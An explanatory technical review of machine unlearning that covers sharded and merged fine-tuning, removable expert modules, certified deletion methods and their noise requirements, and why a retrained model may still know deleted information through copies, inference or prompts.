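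Kuo and colleagues avoid keeping many models by merging them into one. They fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model for each client, then add the resulting weight changes from all clients to the pretrained weights. To delete a client, they repeat that client's fine-tuning to recover its changes and subtract them. The repeated run has to produce identical weights, so it needs the same random seed, software and hardware. Deleting 500 clients one after another takes about 500 training runs, each on one client's data. Retraining a joint model after each deletion would take the equivalent of about 125,000 such runs.

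Merging many models can cancel out what each one learned. When 200 models, each fine-tuned on questions about a different author, were merged, the result was no more likely to give the right answers than the pretrained model. Kuo and colleagues solved this by storing, for each client, a mask that selects which weight changes to apply when serving that client. This raised the probability of the right answers to 99%.

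Earlier masking methods calculated each mask from the merged model, so every mask depended on every client. Deleting one of 500 clients meant fine-tuning again for the other 499. The new method randomly assigns each weight a permitted direction, up or down, before any training. A client's mask records which weights moved in the permitted direction, so it depends only on that client's data.

Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024) adapt a language model by placing a few selected training examples in its prompt. The computation needed to delete an example doesn't grow with the size of the model or the dataset.

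### Removable experts

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from fine-tuning to much larger amounts of data. It uses a mixture of experts, a network in which a router chooses which of several sub-networks, called experts, process each piece of text. Shi and colleagues first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (word fragments) of public text. Each data owner then trains an expert on their own data, along with the expert's router entry, and leaves everything else fixed. The expert starts as a copy of the corresponding parts of the public model. Removing the expert and its router entry immediately removes that owner's data from the system.

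The test used seven datasets that stood in for private collections, such as news, computer code and mathematics. Over 31 tasks, the public model averaged 42.4 and the full system averaged 52.4. The full system's score was measured with an optional step that adjusts all the router entries together after merging. This step uses only public text, but a classifier trained on each owner's private data selects some of that text, so an owner's data could still influence the router after their expert is removed. The strict guarantee applies to the version without this step, which scored 51.3.

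Removing the news expert lowered the system's score for writing news and barely affected other tasks. Shi and colleagues had filtered news articles out of the public model's training data, but that model alone still scored 76.0 for writing news, compared with 80.7 for the full system. Withdrawing all the private datasets would therefore leave the system with most of its ability to write news.

Removing an expert deletes an owner's whole dataset. To delete one article and keep the rest, the owner would have to retrain the expert, which originally took 50 billion tokens. To remove a document from the public data, the operator would have to retrain the public model and then all seven experts, because every expert started from that model. Despite these limits, Danish Foundation Models, a project to develop open language models for Danish, built its own architecture on FlexOlmo, according to Ai2's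 *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026).

Other removable modules are meant to isolate a capability rather than the influence of particular records. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) steers what a model learns from certain kinds of data into separate modules during pretraining, so that a developer can later remove a capability. Whether the capability is gone has to be tested experimentally, and the paper compares its models with ones trained on filtered data. *Pristine Models* (2026), which also builds detachable modules, found that unsafe knowledge was poorly isolated unless training included explicit controls to keep it separate.

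### When only the fine-tuning is sharded

The methods that shard fine-tuning all start from a model pretrained on a huge, undivided collection of text. Their reference for exact deletion is that same pretrained model, fine-tuned without the deleted records. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that deletion requests affect only the fine-tuning data. Kuo and colleagues state that exact unlearning cannot be applied to the pretrained model. Alkhatib and colleagues say the same of exact methods in general, because these usually need a particular training procedure from the start.

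Suppose a patient's blog post about an illness was in both a company's fine-tuning data and the web pages used for pretraining. The company deletes the post from the fine-tuning data and retrains the affected adapter. This deletion is exact, but the reference model also starts from pretrained weights that the post influenced. If pretraining alone was enough for a model to memorize the post, both models may be able to reproduce it.

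Much of what a fine-tuned model can do comes from pretraining. Llama3-8B scored 62.2 on MMLU before fine-tuning and 59.6 after fine-tuning with S3T. Deleting every fine-tuning record would switch off all the adapters and raise the score back to 62.2. When Kuo and colleagues deleted all 500 of their clients, accuracy fell only to the level of the pretrained model.

Bourtoule and colleagues objected that Guo and colleagues handled complex models by pretraining on public data, for which they gave no guarantee. SISA has the same limitation when it relies on a pretrained model, as it did in Bourtoule and colleagues' own best remedy for lost accuracy. Their ten CIFAR-100 models all started from one model trained on all of ImageNet, so deleting a single ImageNet photograph exactly would have meant retraining that model and then all ten others.

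## How can a model be certified without retraining it?

The usual way to certify a deletion is to move the model's weights close to where retraining would have put them, prove a limit on the remaining error, and add enough random noise to hide an error of that size. Enough noise alone would satisfy the definition, so *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) also requires the result to stay close to the best possible model. Designers of these methods put most of their effort into keeping the error small, because a larger error needs more noise, and noise reduces accuracy.

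### One Newton step for a linear model

Training a linear model finds the weights where the loss, the total error on the training data, is lowest. At those weights, the slope of the loss (its gradient) is zero. When the operator removes a record's error from the total, the lowest point moves, and the slope at the old weights is no longer zero. A Newton step estimates the distance to the new lowest point by dividing this slope by the curvature of the remaining loss.

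Removing 100 from the values 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 shows how this works. The mean of all five, 40, is the number w that minimizes the sum of ½(w − y)² over the values y. Without 100, the slope of that sum at w = 40 is 30 + 20 + 10 + 0 = 60, and the curvature is 4, one for each remaining value. The Newton step therefore gives 40 − 60/4 = 25, exactly the mean of the remaining four.

Guo and colleagues write the general step as:

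w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here w* is the original weights, Δ is the deleted record's contribution to the slope, and H is the curvature matrix of the loss on the remaining records. In least-squares regression the curvature is the same everywhere, so the step is exact and needs no noise. In logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, the curvature changes as the weights move, so the step slightly misses the minimum. The slope at the point it reaches is called the gradient residual.

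Even a tiny residual can reveal the record, because its direction depends on what the record contained. Guo and colleagues hide the residual by changing the original training. They draw a secret list b of random numbers, one per weight, and add b·w to the loss, where w is the list of weights. Training now ends where the slope of the ordinary loss is −b instead of zero.

An observer who knows every retained record can calculate that slope. A retrained model gives −b, and an unlearned model gives −b + u, where u is the residual. If the random numbers are large compared with u, the observer can't tell whether u is present. For bell-curve noise, the rule is:

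standard deviation = (c / ε) × (limit on the residual), where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

At an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.0001, c is about 4.4, so the noise needs a standard deviation 4.4 times the largest residual the proof allows.

### How much noise the worst case requires

For a single deletion from n records, Guo and colleagues prove that the length of the residual is at most:

4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

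C limits the slope that any one record can contribute, and γ limits how fast a record's curvature can change. λ is the strength of regularization, a penalty on large weights. For logistic regression with inputs scaled to a length of at most 1, C is 1 and γ is 1/4, so the limit is 1/(λ²(n − 1)). With 60,001 records, the limit is about 0.17 when λ is 0.01 and about 17 when λ is 0.001.

At an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.0001, the random numbers in b then need a standard deviation of about 0.73 in the first case and 73 in the second. The more curvature the rest of the loss has, the less this noise moves the weights. The penalty alone supplies a curvature of λ(n − 1), which is 600 in the first case and 60 in the second. Where the data supply none, the noise shifts a weight by about 0.0012 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, so making the penalty ten times weaker makes the shift a thousand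 times larger. A shift of 1.2 in the weighted sum changes a predicted probability of 50% to 77%.

The limit also grows in proportion to the number of deletions. With λ at 0.01, a hundred successive deletions could leave a residual of about 17, as large as a single deletion could with λ at 0.001. Deleting the same hundred records in one batch raises the limit to about 1,670, because the method then calculates the curvature only once and the limit grows with the square of the batch size.

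The operator has to choose the noise level at training time, before anyone requests a deletion. This choice sets a limit on the total residual. Each deletion adds to the residual, and when the total reaches the limit, the operator must retrain.

Guo and colleagues also derive a tighter limit on the residual from the actual data at each deletion. For a model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s, this limit was several orders of magnitude lower than the worst-case limit, and the true residual was much lower still. Oddly shaped digits were harder to remove than typical ones because they had affected the weights more.

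In a larger test, the linear model classified scenes in a million photographs. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3% in exchange for allowing more than 10,000 deletions before retraining. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training. But the model's features came from a network pretrained on other images, and the certificate doesn't cover that network.

If the feature network has also learned from private data, the operator can train it with differential privacy and add its epsilon to that of the linear model. On photographed house numbers, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy at an epsilon of about 0.1, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

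### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

The Newton step is hard to apply to a whole neural network. The curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so for a network with 11 million weights it would need about 500 terabytes. The loss also has many low points, and retraining may end at a different one from the original training. The proof then no longer bounds the distance between the unlearned and retrained models.

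Koloskova and colleagues make the starting weights matter very little, rather than trying to show that the original weights are close to the retrained ones. They first scale the weights down if their norm exceeds a fixed cap. They then train on the retain set for a small number of steps, capping the norm of each gradient and adding noise to every weight at every step. The caps limit how far apart two runs can be, and the noise gradually blurs the difference between their starting points. The amount of noise depends on the caps, the step size and the number of steps, but not on the shape of the loss.

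Afterwards, ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set restores accuracy. The fine-tuning doesn't weaken the certificate, because it uses only the unlearned model and data that nobody has asked to delete.

The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a network with about 20,000 parameters. The forget set was a random tenth of the data, epsilon was 1 and delta was 0.00001. The table shows how many epochs (passes through the data) each method needed to reach a given accuracy. The last column is for a simpler method that adds all the noise at once and then fine-tunes.

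| Accuracy | Retraining | Noisy fine-tuning | Noise all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 40% | 18 | 10 | 12 |
| 50% | 30 | 23 | 25 |

These are low accuracies for CIFAR-10, and the relative saving shrinks as accuracy rises from 40% to 50%. Koloskova and colleagues got higher accuracy by freezing a network pretrained on public images and training only a small three-layer network on top. This model reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in nine epochs, about 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, it took 32 epochs to reach 60%, compared with 34 for retraining.

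It is unclear whether the savings come from what the original model had learned. In one CIFAR-10 run, each of 30 noisy steps halved the existing weights, leaving about a billionth of their starting values. Accuracy dropped to almost zero, but fine-tuning overtook retraining within about an epoch. Koloskova and colleagues take this fast recovery as a sign that the noisy steps do not completely erase the earlier training.

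Their certificate makes that explanation unlikely. The proof relies only on a cap on the length of the starting weights, so it also covers a run that starts with every weight at zero. Suppose runs that start from the original model reach 40% accuracy within ten epochs 99 times in 100. At an epsilon of 1, runs that start from zero must then do so at least 97 times in 100. Most of the saving should therefore be available without the original model, perhaps because the noisy steps produce a better starting point than the one retraining used.

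The noise is a bigger problem for larger networks because its total size grows with the number of weights. In the same run, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 per weight. Across 20,000 weights, that produces a random change of length about 35 at each step, compared with a cap of 20 on the starting weights. Across 11 million weights, the length would be about 835. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence on the number of parameters makes the method difficult to scale.

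### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

Another approach restarts training from a saved checkpoint. In *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024), Mu and Klabjan save a checkpoint some way before the end of training. To delete records, they load it, repeat the remaining steps on the retain set only, and add noise to the final weights. They also add noise to the original model before using it. The method needs noise because the deleted records have already influenced the checkpoint, whereas SISA goes back to a checkpoint from before the record was used.

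Two training runs that start from the same weights, one with the forget set and one without, drift apart as training goes on, so an earlier checkpoint is closer to the path that retraining would have taken. Rewinding to the start is the same as retraining and needs no noise. But the proof must allow for the gap to grow at every step, including the steps after rewinding. If each step could widen it by 0.1%, 10,000 steps could multiply an early gap by about 22,000.

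Mu and Klabjan tested the method on ResNet-18, an image network with 11,160,258 parameters in their version. They trained it to classify photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female, then deleted all photographs of a few celebrities, about 2% of the data. Training took 4.57 hours. Unlearning took 0.91 hours when they repeated the last 19% of the steps and 2.06 hours when they repeated the last 44%.

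With noise of 0.01 per weight, the unlearned models scored 0.956 and 0.962 on test photographs, compared with 0.984 for a model retrained without noise. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random pair of photographs, one from each class, in the right order.

But the certificate for these models is weak. Mu and Klabjan report that their method and the other certified methods they tested were reasonably accurate only at very high values of epsilon, where they treat epsilon as a relative setting rather than a meaningful guarantee. The theorem also requires limits, valid for all possible weights, on the gradient and how fast it changes. They estimated both limits from samples, but the largest value in a sample can easily be lower than the true maximum, which would make the noise too small for the proof to hold.

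The proof also assumed that each training step used the whole dataset, while the experiment used batches of 512 photographs. *Descend or Rewind?* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) extends the proof to random batches. It compares two runs that draw the same batches wherever possible, and bounds the average distance between them. A few runs can still end up much further apart than the average, and the noise needed to cover them grows in proportion to 1/δ. Reducing δ from 10^-5 to 10^-6 takes more than ten times as much noise, compared with about 9% more under the rule for linear models.

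### What happens over many deletions

Each approximate deletion starts from the result of the previous one, so errors can build up. The number of weights matters too. For models with about as many weights as records, Zou, Auddy and colleagues needed two Newton steps even for a single deletion under a certificate based on epsilon alone (*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, 2025).

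Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, extended the analysis to long series of deletions, with both epsilon and delta. The number of Newton steps per deletion depends on what the certificate covers and what the operator may store:

| What the certificate covers | Operator keeps a private, noise-free model | Operator keeps only the published model |
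|---|---|---|
| Each published model separately | 1 step | 2 steps |
| The whole series of published models | 2 steps | 3 steps |

A few Newton steps are enough because each step reduces a large error by much more than the new error it adds. In a simulation with 1,200 records and 300 weights, Shang and colleagues deleted 300 records one at a time, keeping only the published models and certifying the whole series. At the last deletion, the starting weights were on average about 3,350 times the allowed distance from the retrained model. One step reduced this to 139 times, and the final weights were well within the limit. In a separate simulation with much less evenly spread data, gradient descent needed about 125 times as much computation as the Newton steps.

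When the certificate covers a whole series of deletions, the noise still grows, but only with the square root of the number of deletions, so a hundred deletions need ten times the noise of one.

### Getting the same certificate with less noise

Many certified methods take their noise level from differential privacy, which has to hide the largest change that one record could make in *any* dataset. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, observe that unlearning needs less noise because the unlearned and retrained models share the same retain set. The noise only has to hide the largest change that a deleted record could have made when added to that set.

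Suppose a company publishes its employees' median salary and allows for salaries from 0 to 1,000,000. After a deletion, the retained salaries are 30,000, 31,000, 32,000, 33,000 and 34,000. Whatever the deleted salary was, it could have moved the median by at most 500. In a dataset with three salaries of 0 and two of 1,000,000, adding a salary of 1,000,000 would move the median from 0 to 500,000. Differential privacy has to allow for that dataset, so noise scaled to the largest possible change would be a thousand times greater than noise scaled to 500.

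The same idea helps with the Newton step. The usual proof uses only the curvature the penalty guarantees, λ, but the retained data often supply much more. If the true curvature is λ_R, the noise can be multiplied by (λ/λ_R)³. A model with λ at 0.001 and a true curvature of 0.01 needs only a thousandth of the noise. Weak penalties often give the most accurate models. Heinzler and colleagues found that with weak penalties, worst-case noise reduced a digit classifier's accuracy almost to chance, while the new noise level brought it close to the accuracy of retraining.

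The drawback is that the noise level now depends on the retained data, so the certificate doesn't necessarily protect the people whose records remain. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) goes further and adjusts the noise to the particular record being deleted, which could help with typical records that barely affected the model. So far its guarantees are for ridge regression, a linear method. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that most existing methods assume the deleted records are a random sample, and that they add far too much noise when those records are unusual.

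### What each certificate depends on

A certificate is only as good as its assumptions, and some are much easier to meet than others.

| Method | Main assumptions | What goes wrong if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step (Guo and colleagues) | The loss has a single lowest point and training reaches it; each record's slope and change in curvature have known limits | The residual can exceed the proven limit, and the noise may not hide it |
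| Noisy fine-tuning (Koloskova and colleagues) | The code applies the caps and adds fresh noise at every step | A missing cap or reused noise invalidates the proof |
| Rewinding (Mu and Klabjan) | The gradient changes smoothly, within known limits; training uses plain gradient descent with a fixed step size | Limits set too low give too little noise; the proof doesn't cover optimizers such as Adam |
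| Repeated Newton steps (Shang and colleagues) | The loss has a single lowest point; features follow a bell curve; requests don't depend on published models | The stated number of steps may be too few, or the certificate may not cover the requests |
| Noise based on the retain set (Heinzler and colleagues) | The operator can calculate how sensitive the model is, given the retained data | Too low an estimate gives too little noise |

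Noisy fine-tuning has the most dependable assumptions because the operator can enforce them in code. The other methods rely on assumptions about the loss or the data that are hard to establish for a large network. Mu and Klabjan, for example, had to alter ResNet-18 to fit their theory, replacing its activation functions with smoother ones and removing batch normalization, a standard component that helps training.

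The ResNet-18 is the largest fully trained network in these experiments, but its epsilon was too high to guarantee much. At an epsilon of 1, the largest network, excluding small ones trained on top of frozen public networks, is the CIFAR-10 network with 20,000 parameters. Llama2-13B, the language model in the test of S3T, has more than a thousand times as many parameters as ResNet-18.

### Why the operator has to keep the training data

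The Newton step, noisy fine-tuning and rewinding all use the retain set at the time of deletion, so the operator must store it for as long as people may request deletions. Some uncertified methods are more convenient because they need only the model and the records to be deleted. For instance, a method may train the model to do worse on those records.

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that, for many learning methods, unlearning from only the model and the deleted examples cannot give a useful certificate. Suppose a classifier stores its smallest positive training example as its threshold. A dataset with positive examples at 3, 4 and 9 and another with positive examples at 3, 8 and 9 both produce the same model, with a threshold of 3. If the example at 3 is deleted, retraining gives a threshold of 4 for the first dataset and 8 for the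 second. The unlearning method has the same input in both cases, so it can't match both results unless it adds enough noise to make 4 and 8 hard to tell apart.

The problem can be even worse for a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Radić and colleagues show that no method of this type can both keep the classifier useful and guarantee one finite limit that holds for all datasets, even for a single deletion.

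The model can avoid the problem by storing more information about its training data. Radić and colleagues calculate how much a threshold model would need. If it trains on 1,000 records drawn from a million possible values, the ordinary model carries about 10 bits of information about its dataset. To support any request to delete up to 100 records, it would need on the order of 1,000 bits, ignoring constant factors. In some cases, it would have to store as much information as the whole dataset contains. An operator who discards the training data to protect people's privacy may therefore need a model that stores much of that data so that any of it can be deleted later.

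## Why can a model retrained without the data still know what it said?

A retrained model never saw the deleted records, but it may have learned the same things from other data. Sharding, Newton steps and noisy fine-tuning are all designed to match that model, so even when they work perfectly they leave this knowledge in place. They remove only what the deleted records added beyond the remaining data.

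### What a deletion subtracts

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measured this with what is now known as the *memorization score*: how much more often a model gets a record right when that record was in its training data. For a record with input x and label y:

score = P(a model trained on D answers y for x) − P(a model trained on D without the record answers y for x)

The probabilities are over the randomness in training. "Right" means matching the label in the dataset, even if that label is wrong. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model trained on the photograph can learn to answer "chair", but a model trained without it would answer "cat", so the score is high.

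The second probability is the retrained model's accuracy on the deleted record. Moving it to the other side gives:

accuracy before deletion = accuracy after retraining + memorization score

Unlearning removes only the score, which is the difference between how often the original model completes the text correctly and how often a retrained model does. Suppose the original model correctly fills in "Paris" in the deleted travel essay 95% of the time, and a model retrained without the essay does so 90% of the time. The essay's score is 0.05, which is high for one document among thousands that name the capital. If the original model also completes the random 12-digit code 98% of the time, the code's score is almost exactly 0.98, because a retrained model could only guess it.

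The same subtraction works for a forget set with several records, provided that the comparison is with a model retrained without all of them. The individual scores don't add up to the total loss, as an invented case with a second copy of the code shows:

| What the operator deletes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after retraining | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One essay that names Paris | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
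| The only document with the code | 0.98 | almost 0 | 0.98 |
| One of two documents with the code | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Both documents with the code | 0.98 | almost 0 | 0.98 |

When there are two copies, each has a score of only 0.02, although the model gets the code right as often as before. A low score means the model would have learned nearly as much from the rest of the data. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the score in effect measures whether a model can classify an example it wasn't trained on. If a model gets all its training records right, a model retrained without a record that scores 0.3 would still get that record right 70% of the time.

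### How much a typical record adds

Feldman proved that the average score equals the generalization gap, which is the difference between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. This is because a deleted record is new data to the retrained model. If a classifier correctly labels all its training photographs and 75% of new ones, models retrained without one photograph will label that photograph correctly about 75% of the time, on average.

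For a dataset of 50,000 records, finding each record's score by retraining without it would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of ImageNet. For each photograph, they compared the models that had trained on it with those that had not. About 32% of the photographs had a score of 0.3 or more. Photographs with high scores were unusual or mislabelled, while those with low scores were much more typical of their class.

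Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended the score to text by measuring how often a model correctly predicts the next token. They trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of about two million news articles. The models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in articles they had trained on and 31.1%, about two-thirds as many, in articles they had not. Much of their accuracy on the unseen articles comes from grammar and stock phrases rather than from knowledge of what the articles reported.

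For 85% of the articles, the score never rose above 0.2 during training. The highest scores belonged to unusual text, such as articles in capital letters or several languages, followed by reports of specific events. The models were trained for 60 passes through their data, far more than is usual for large language models, and scores rose with more passes. These scores may overstate what a single document adds to a model trained on most of its text only a few times.

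### Copies and paraphrases

Knowledge can survive most obviously in a near-duplicate, a retained text that differs slightly from the deleted one but carries the same content. Zhang and colleagues found about 38,000 articles with at least one near-duplicate in the training set. Those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.39). Two automatically written articles about new stock options, which differed only in details such as the company, dates and prices, each had a score of about 0.036.

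A model retrained without a document can still learn its text from a copy on another website. For example, one news report about a book by the former pope Benedict XVI appeared almost word for word on two sites. Training on one version raised the models' accuracy on the other by 12 percentage points. If the first site had its version deleted but the second version stayed in the training data, a retrained model would still learn much of the same text.

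Removing exact copies may not be enough either. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) both describe models that were trained from scratch without certain passages and could still complete many of them word for word.

After an operator deletes some data, the same knowledge can also remain in a different kind of material. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. The training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it does contain people's own photographs, such as snapshots from Disney World. When prompted with "Mickey Mouse", the model can produce a recognizable Mickey. If a studio had all its own drawings deleted from a similar model's training data, the retrained model might still produce recognizable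 versions of its characters.

Yoon and colleagues argue that a correctly unlearned model should be able to use information that the retain set contains, even if its answer is identical to the deleted text.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Suppose an operator deletes the statement that Dina is Ben's grandmother but keeps the statements that Carla is Ben's mother and that Dina is Carla's mother. Anyone who gets both remaining facts from the model can work out the deleted one. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls a removal "superficial" if the remaining facts still imply the deleted one, and "deep" if they don't.

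Language models can also draw conclusions from scattered documents during training, without being shown the steps. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and places with made-up names. One of these places, "City 50337", had the coordinates of Paris. A typical document gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer, and added noise to the distances.

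No document named the place or its country, but the fine-tuned models correctly answered questions such as which country City 50337 was in and what people commonly ate there more often than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses. A model that had not trained on the documents did little better than the baseline, even with up to 200 of them in its prompt. The fine-tuned models had probably worked out the location during training rather than when questioned.

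Deleting any one of the roughly 5,000 documents about City 50337 would have made hardly any difference to what the model learned. If another document had stated outright that City 50337 was Paris, a model retrained without that document could still have inferred this from the distances.

The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some simple mathematical functions from examples of their inputs and outputs, and smaller models had particular trouble with complex structures. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave to both. Both models are now several generations old, so the experiment shows that this kind of inference is possible but is little guide to how well current models can do it.

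### Skills learned from other data

A deleted record may also have been one of many that taught the model a general skill. A classifier retrained without one photograph of a cat will usually still label that photograph correctly, because it learned what cats look like from other pictures.

Yoon and colleagues describe a company that trains its model on step-by-step mathematical solutions written by another company's model, without permission, and later has to unlearn them. If the model improved at mathematics only because of those solutions, a model retrained without them would lack the improvement, and the unlearned model has to lose it too. If textbooks in the retain set taught the same methods, the retrained model would still have the skill. Stopping the model from reproducing the solutions would not show where the skill came from.

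General patterns can reveal personal information as well. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, an operator retrains a model without one person's data but keeps the records of many similar people. A user who puts the person's address and demographic details in a prompt may get an accurate guess about their health. The same thing happened to Mary, the smoker in Dwork's parable.

### Information supplied in the prompt

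Even if no retained document contains a piece of information, a user can put it in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues point out in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that language models can use new definitions and instructions from a prompt without further training. They call the return of removed knowledge in this way "ununlearning".

They illustrate it with a toy model of concepts. A cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger. The model still knows what cats are, and it still needs "big" and "striped" to recognize zebras. A user can therefore define a "tiger" in the prompt as a big, striped cat, and the unlearned model would then answer questions about tigers much as the original did.

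Matching the retrained model more closely cannot prevent this, because the retrained model can use the same definition. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to prevent certain uses must also filter a model's inputs and outputs.

Shumailov and colleagues support their argument with examples rather than measurements, and its strength depends on what the user already knows. A user can put the 12-digit code back into the model through a prompt only if they already know the code. The concept of a tiger is easier to restore, because a short definition lets the user draw on everything the model knows about cats. Shumailov and colleagues therefore limit their claim to unlearning meant to prevent unwanted uses, and exclude deletion for privacy.

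### Removing records or removing a behaviour

Someone who wants a model to lose the knowledge itself needs a different reference model. Triantafillou and colleagues define two goals that both start from the same forget set, S:

- **Untraining** produces a model that is hard to distinguish from A(D∖S), the model retrained without S. This is the goal of certified unlearning as earlier sections defined it.
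- **Unlearning**, in their narrower sense, produces a model that is hard to distinguish from A(D∖S_full). Here S_full is the set of *all* training examples that express some behaviour or concept, and S contains only some representative ones.

A dataset of shapes illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. The forget set contains two circles and a star, and the retain set has many other circles but few other stars. After untraining, the model still gets the two deleted circles right, because it learned about circles from the retain set, but it gets the deleted star wrong. After unlearning, it gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set.

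What untraining does to a model depends on two kinds of influence. *Self-influence* is another name for the memorization score: the effect of a record on the model's accuracy on that same record. *Cross-influence* is its effect on the model's accuracy on a different record. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

| Self-influence of S | Cross-influence of S | Result of untraining | Example |
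|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model does not change | The essay that names Paris |
| High | Low | The model gets S wrong and is otherwise unharmed | The document with the code |
| High | High | The model gets S wrong and does worse on other records too | The only photograph of a rare kind of bird |

In ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 cases like the bird. In each, a training photograph had a score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on a particular test photograph by at least 15 percentage points. These cases involved 1,462 test photographs, and for 1,298 of them only one training photograph had such a large effect. Deleting that training photograph would make the model noticeably worse at recognizing the test photograph.

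The table has no row for low self-influence and high cross-influence. Zhang and colleagues' measurements suggest that this combination is rare, since articles with low self-influence had little effect on the models' accuracy on any other article the researchers checked.

Triantafillou and colleagues also say that if S contains only records with very low memorization scores, the operator can untrain S by leaving the model unchanged. This works when S contains a few of many similar records, but it can fail when S contains every copy of something. In the earlier example with two copies of the code, each document had a score of 0.02. An operator relying only on those scores would leave the model unchanged, even though a model retrained without both documents would have lost the code.

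The two goals coincide when S contains every training example of the behaviour, making it identical to S_full. If only one document contains the code, deleting that document achieves both goals. For the capital of France, the goals differ greatly because S is a single essay, while S_full contains thousands of documents, perhaps including ones that only imply the answer, such as a guidebook that places the Eiffel Tower in the French capital.

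Confusing the goals can make a method that works as designed look broken. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which the operator had found only some of the corrupted records in a training set. Methods designed for untraining failed badly at removing the corruption. But a model retrained without the records the operator had found would still have trained on the other corrupted records, so matching that model might not have removed the problem.

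### A private model that needs no change

Deleting a record and removing a behaviour differ most for a model trained with differential privacy. The operator can leave such a model unchanged after a request to delete any single record. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that removing a whole behaviour from the same model could require a large change, because differential privacy does not stop the model from learning general patterns.

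Feldman showed that differential privacy limits every record's memorization score to at most e^ε − 1 + δ. With an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of 0.00001, the limit is about 0.105. The travel essay's score of 0.05 is within this limit, but the code's score of 0.98 is far above it. A private model could hardly learn the code, because it would produce it with a probability of at most about 10^-5, which is also the maximum for an unlearned model certified with this delta.

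The same model can learn that Paris is the capital of France, because the limit on what it learns from a group of records grows with the size of the group. With delta at 0, the standard guarantee for k records has an epsilon of kε. If epsilon is 0.1 per record, 5,000 documents that name Paris have a combined epsilon of 500, which in practice allows any difference. The documents can therefore determine the model's answer together, even though no single writer's document can affect it much.

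Privacy makes a model less accurate on rare cases. Feldman argues that in real data, many kinds of example occur only once in a training set, and that a model often has to memorize such an example to do well on others of its kind. A private model cannot do this reliably. Feldman cites an experiment on photographed house numbers in which privacy reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7%.

### Would a larger forget set solve the problem?

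If the retain set still contains the knowledge, an operator could delete more data. An operator who could find all of S_full could add it to the forget set, and ordinary certified unlearning would then remove the behaviour as well as the records.

Removing data to remove knowledge works best when that knowledge is in a recognizable part of the data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes using lists of blocked terms and machine learning classifiers to filter documents related to biological threats out of a pretraining dataset of hundreds of millions of documents. It reports that this filtering prevented language models trained from scratch from acquiring the targeted knowledge.

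*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites tests on language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. Larger models may therefore not be better at filling the gaps from related material.

When a fact follows from others, the operator also has to decide which supporting facts to remove. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) treats facts as links in a network and looks for a minimal set of links whose removal breaks every chain it has found that leads to the target. In the family example, suppose the model has also learned that Eve is Carla's full sister and that Dina is Eve's mother. The model can then work out in two ways that Dina is Ben's grandmother. Both rely on Carla being Ben's mother, so removing that one fact breaks both chains. But the model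 then loses a fact nobody asked it to forget, and any chain the method has not found stays intact.

Removal does more damage to the model's other abilities when the target shares features with things the developer wants to keep. To stop the toy model from recognizing a tiger that someone has described to it, the developer could remove "striped", but then the model could no longer recognize zebras. Bogen and colleagues raise the same problem with Spiderman. Removing the copyrighted images would still leave photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes. Removing everything to do with comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form might work, but it would ruin the model for many other purposes.

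Chemistry is harder still. Bogen and colleagues note that a high school course contains enough to work out the formulas of toxic molecules, although each lesson is harmless and useful on its own. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) favours filtering but says it is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses. It suggests that a developer could give the public a filtered model and trusted users one with the full capability.

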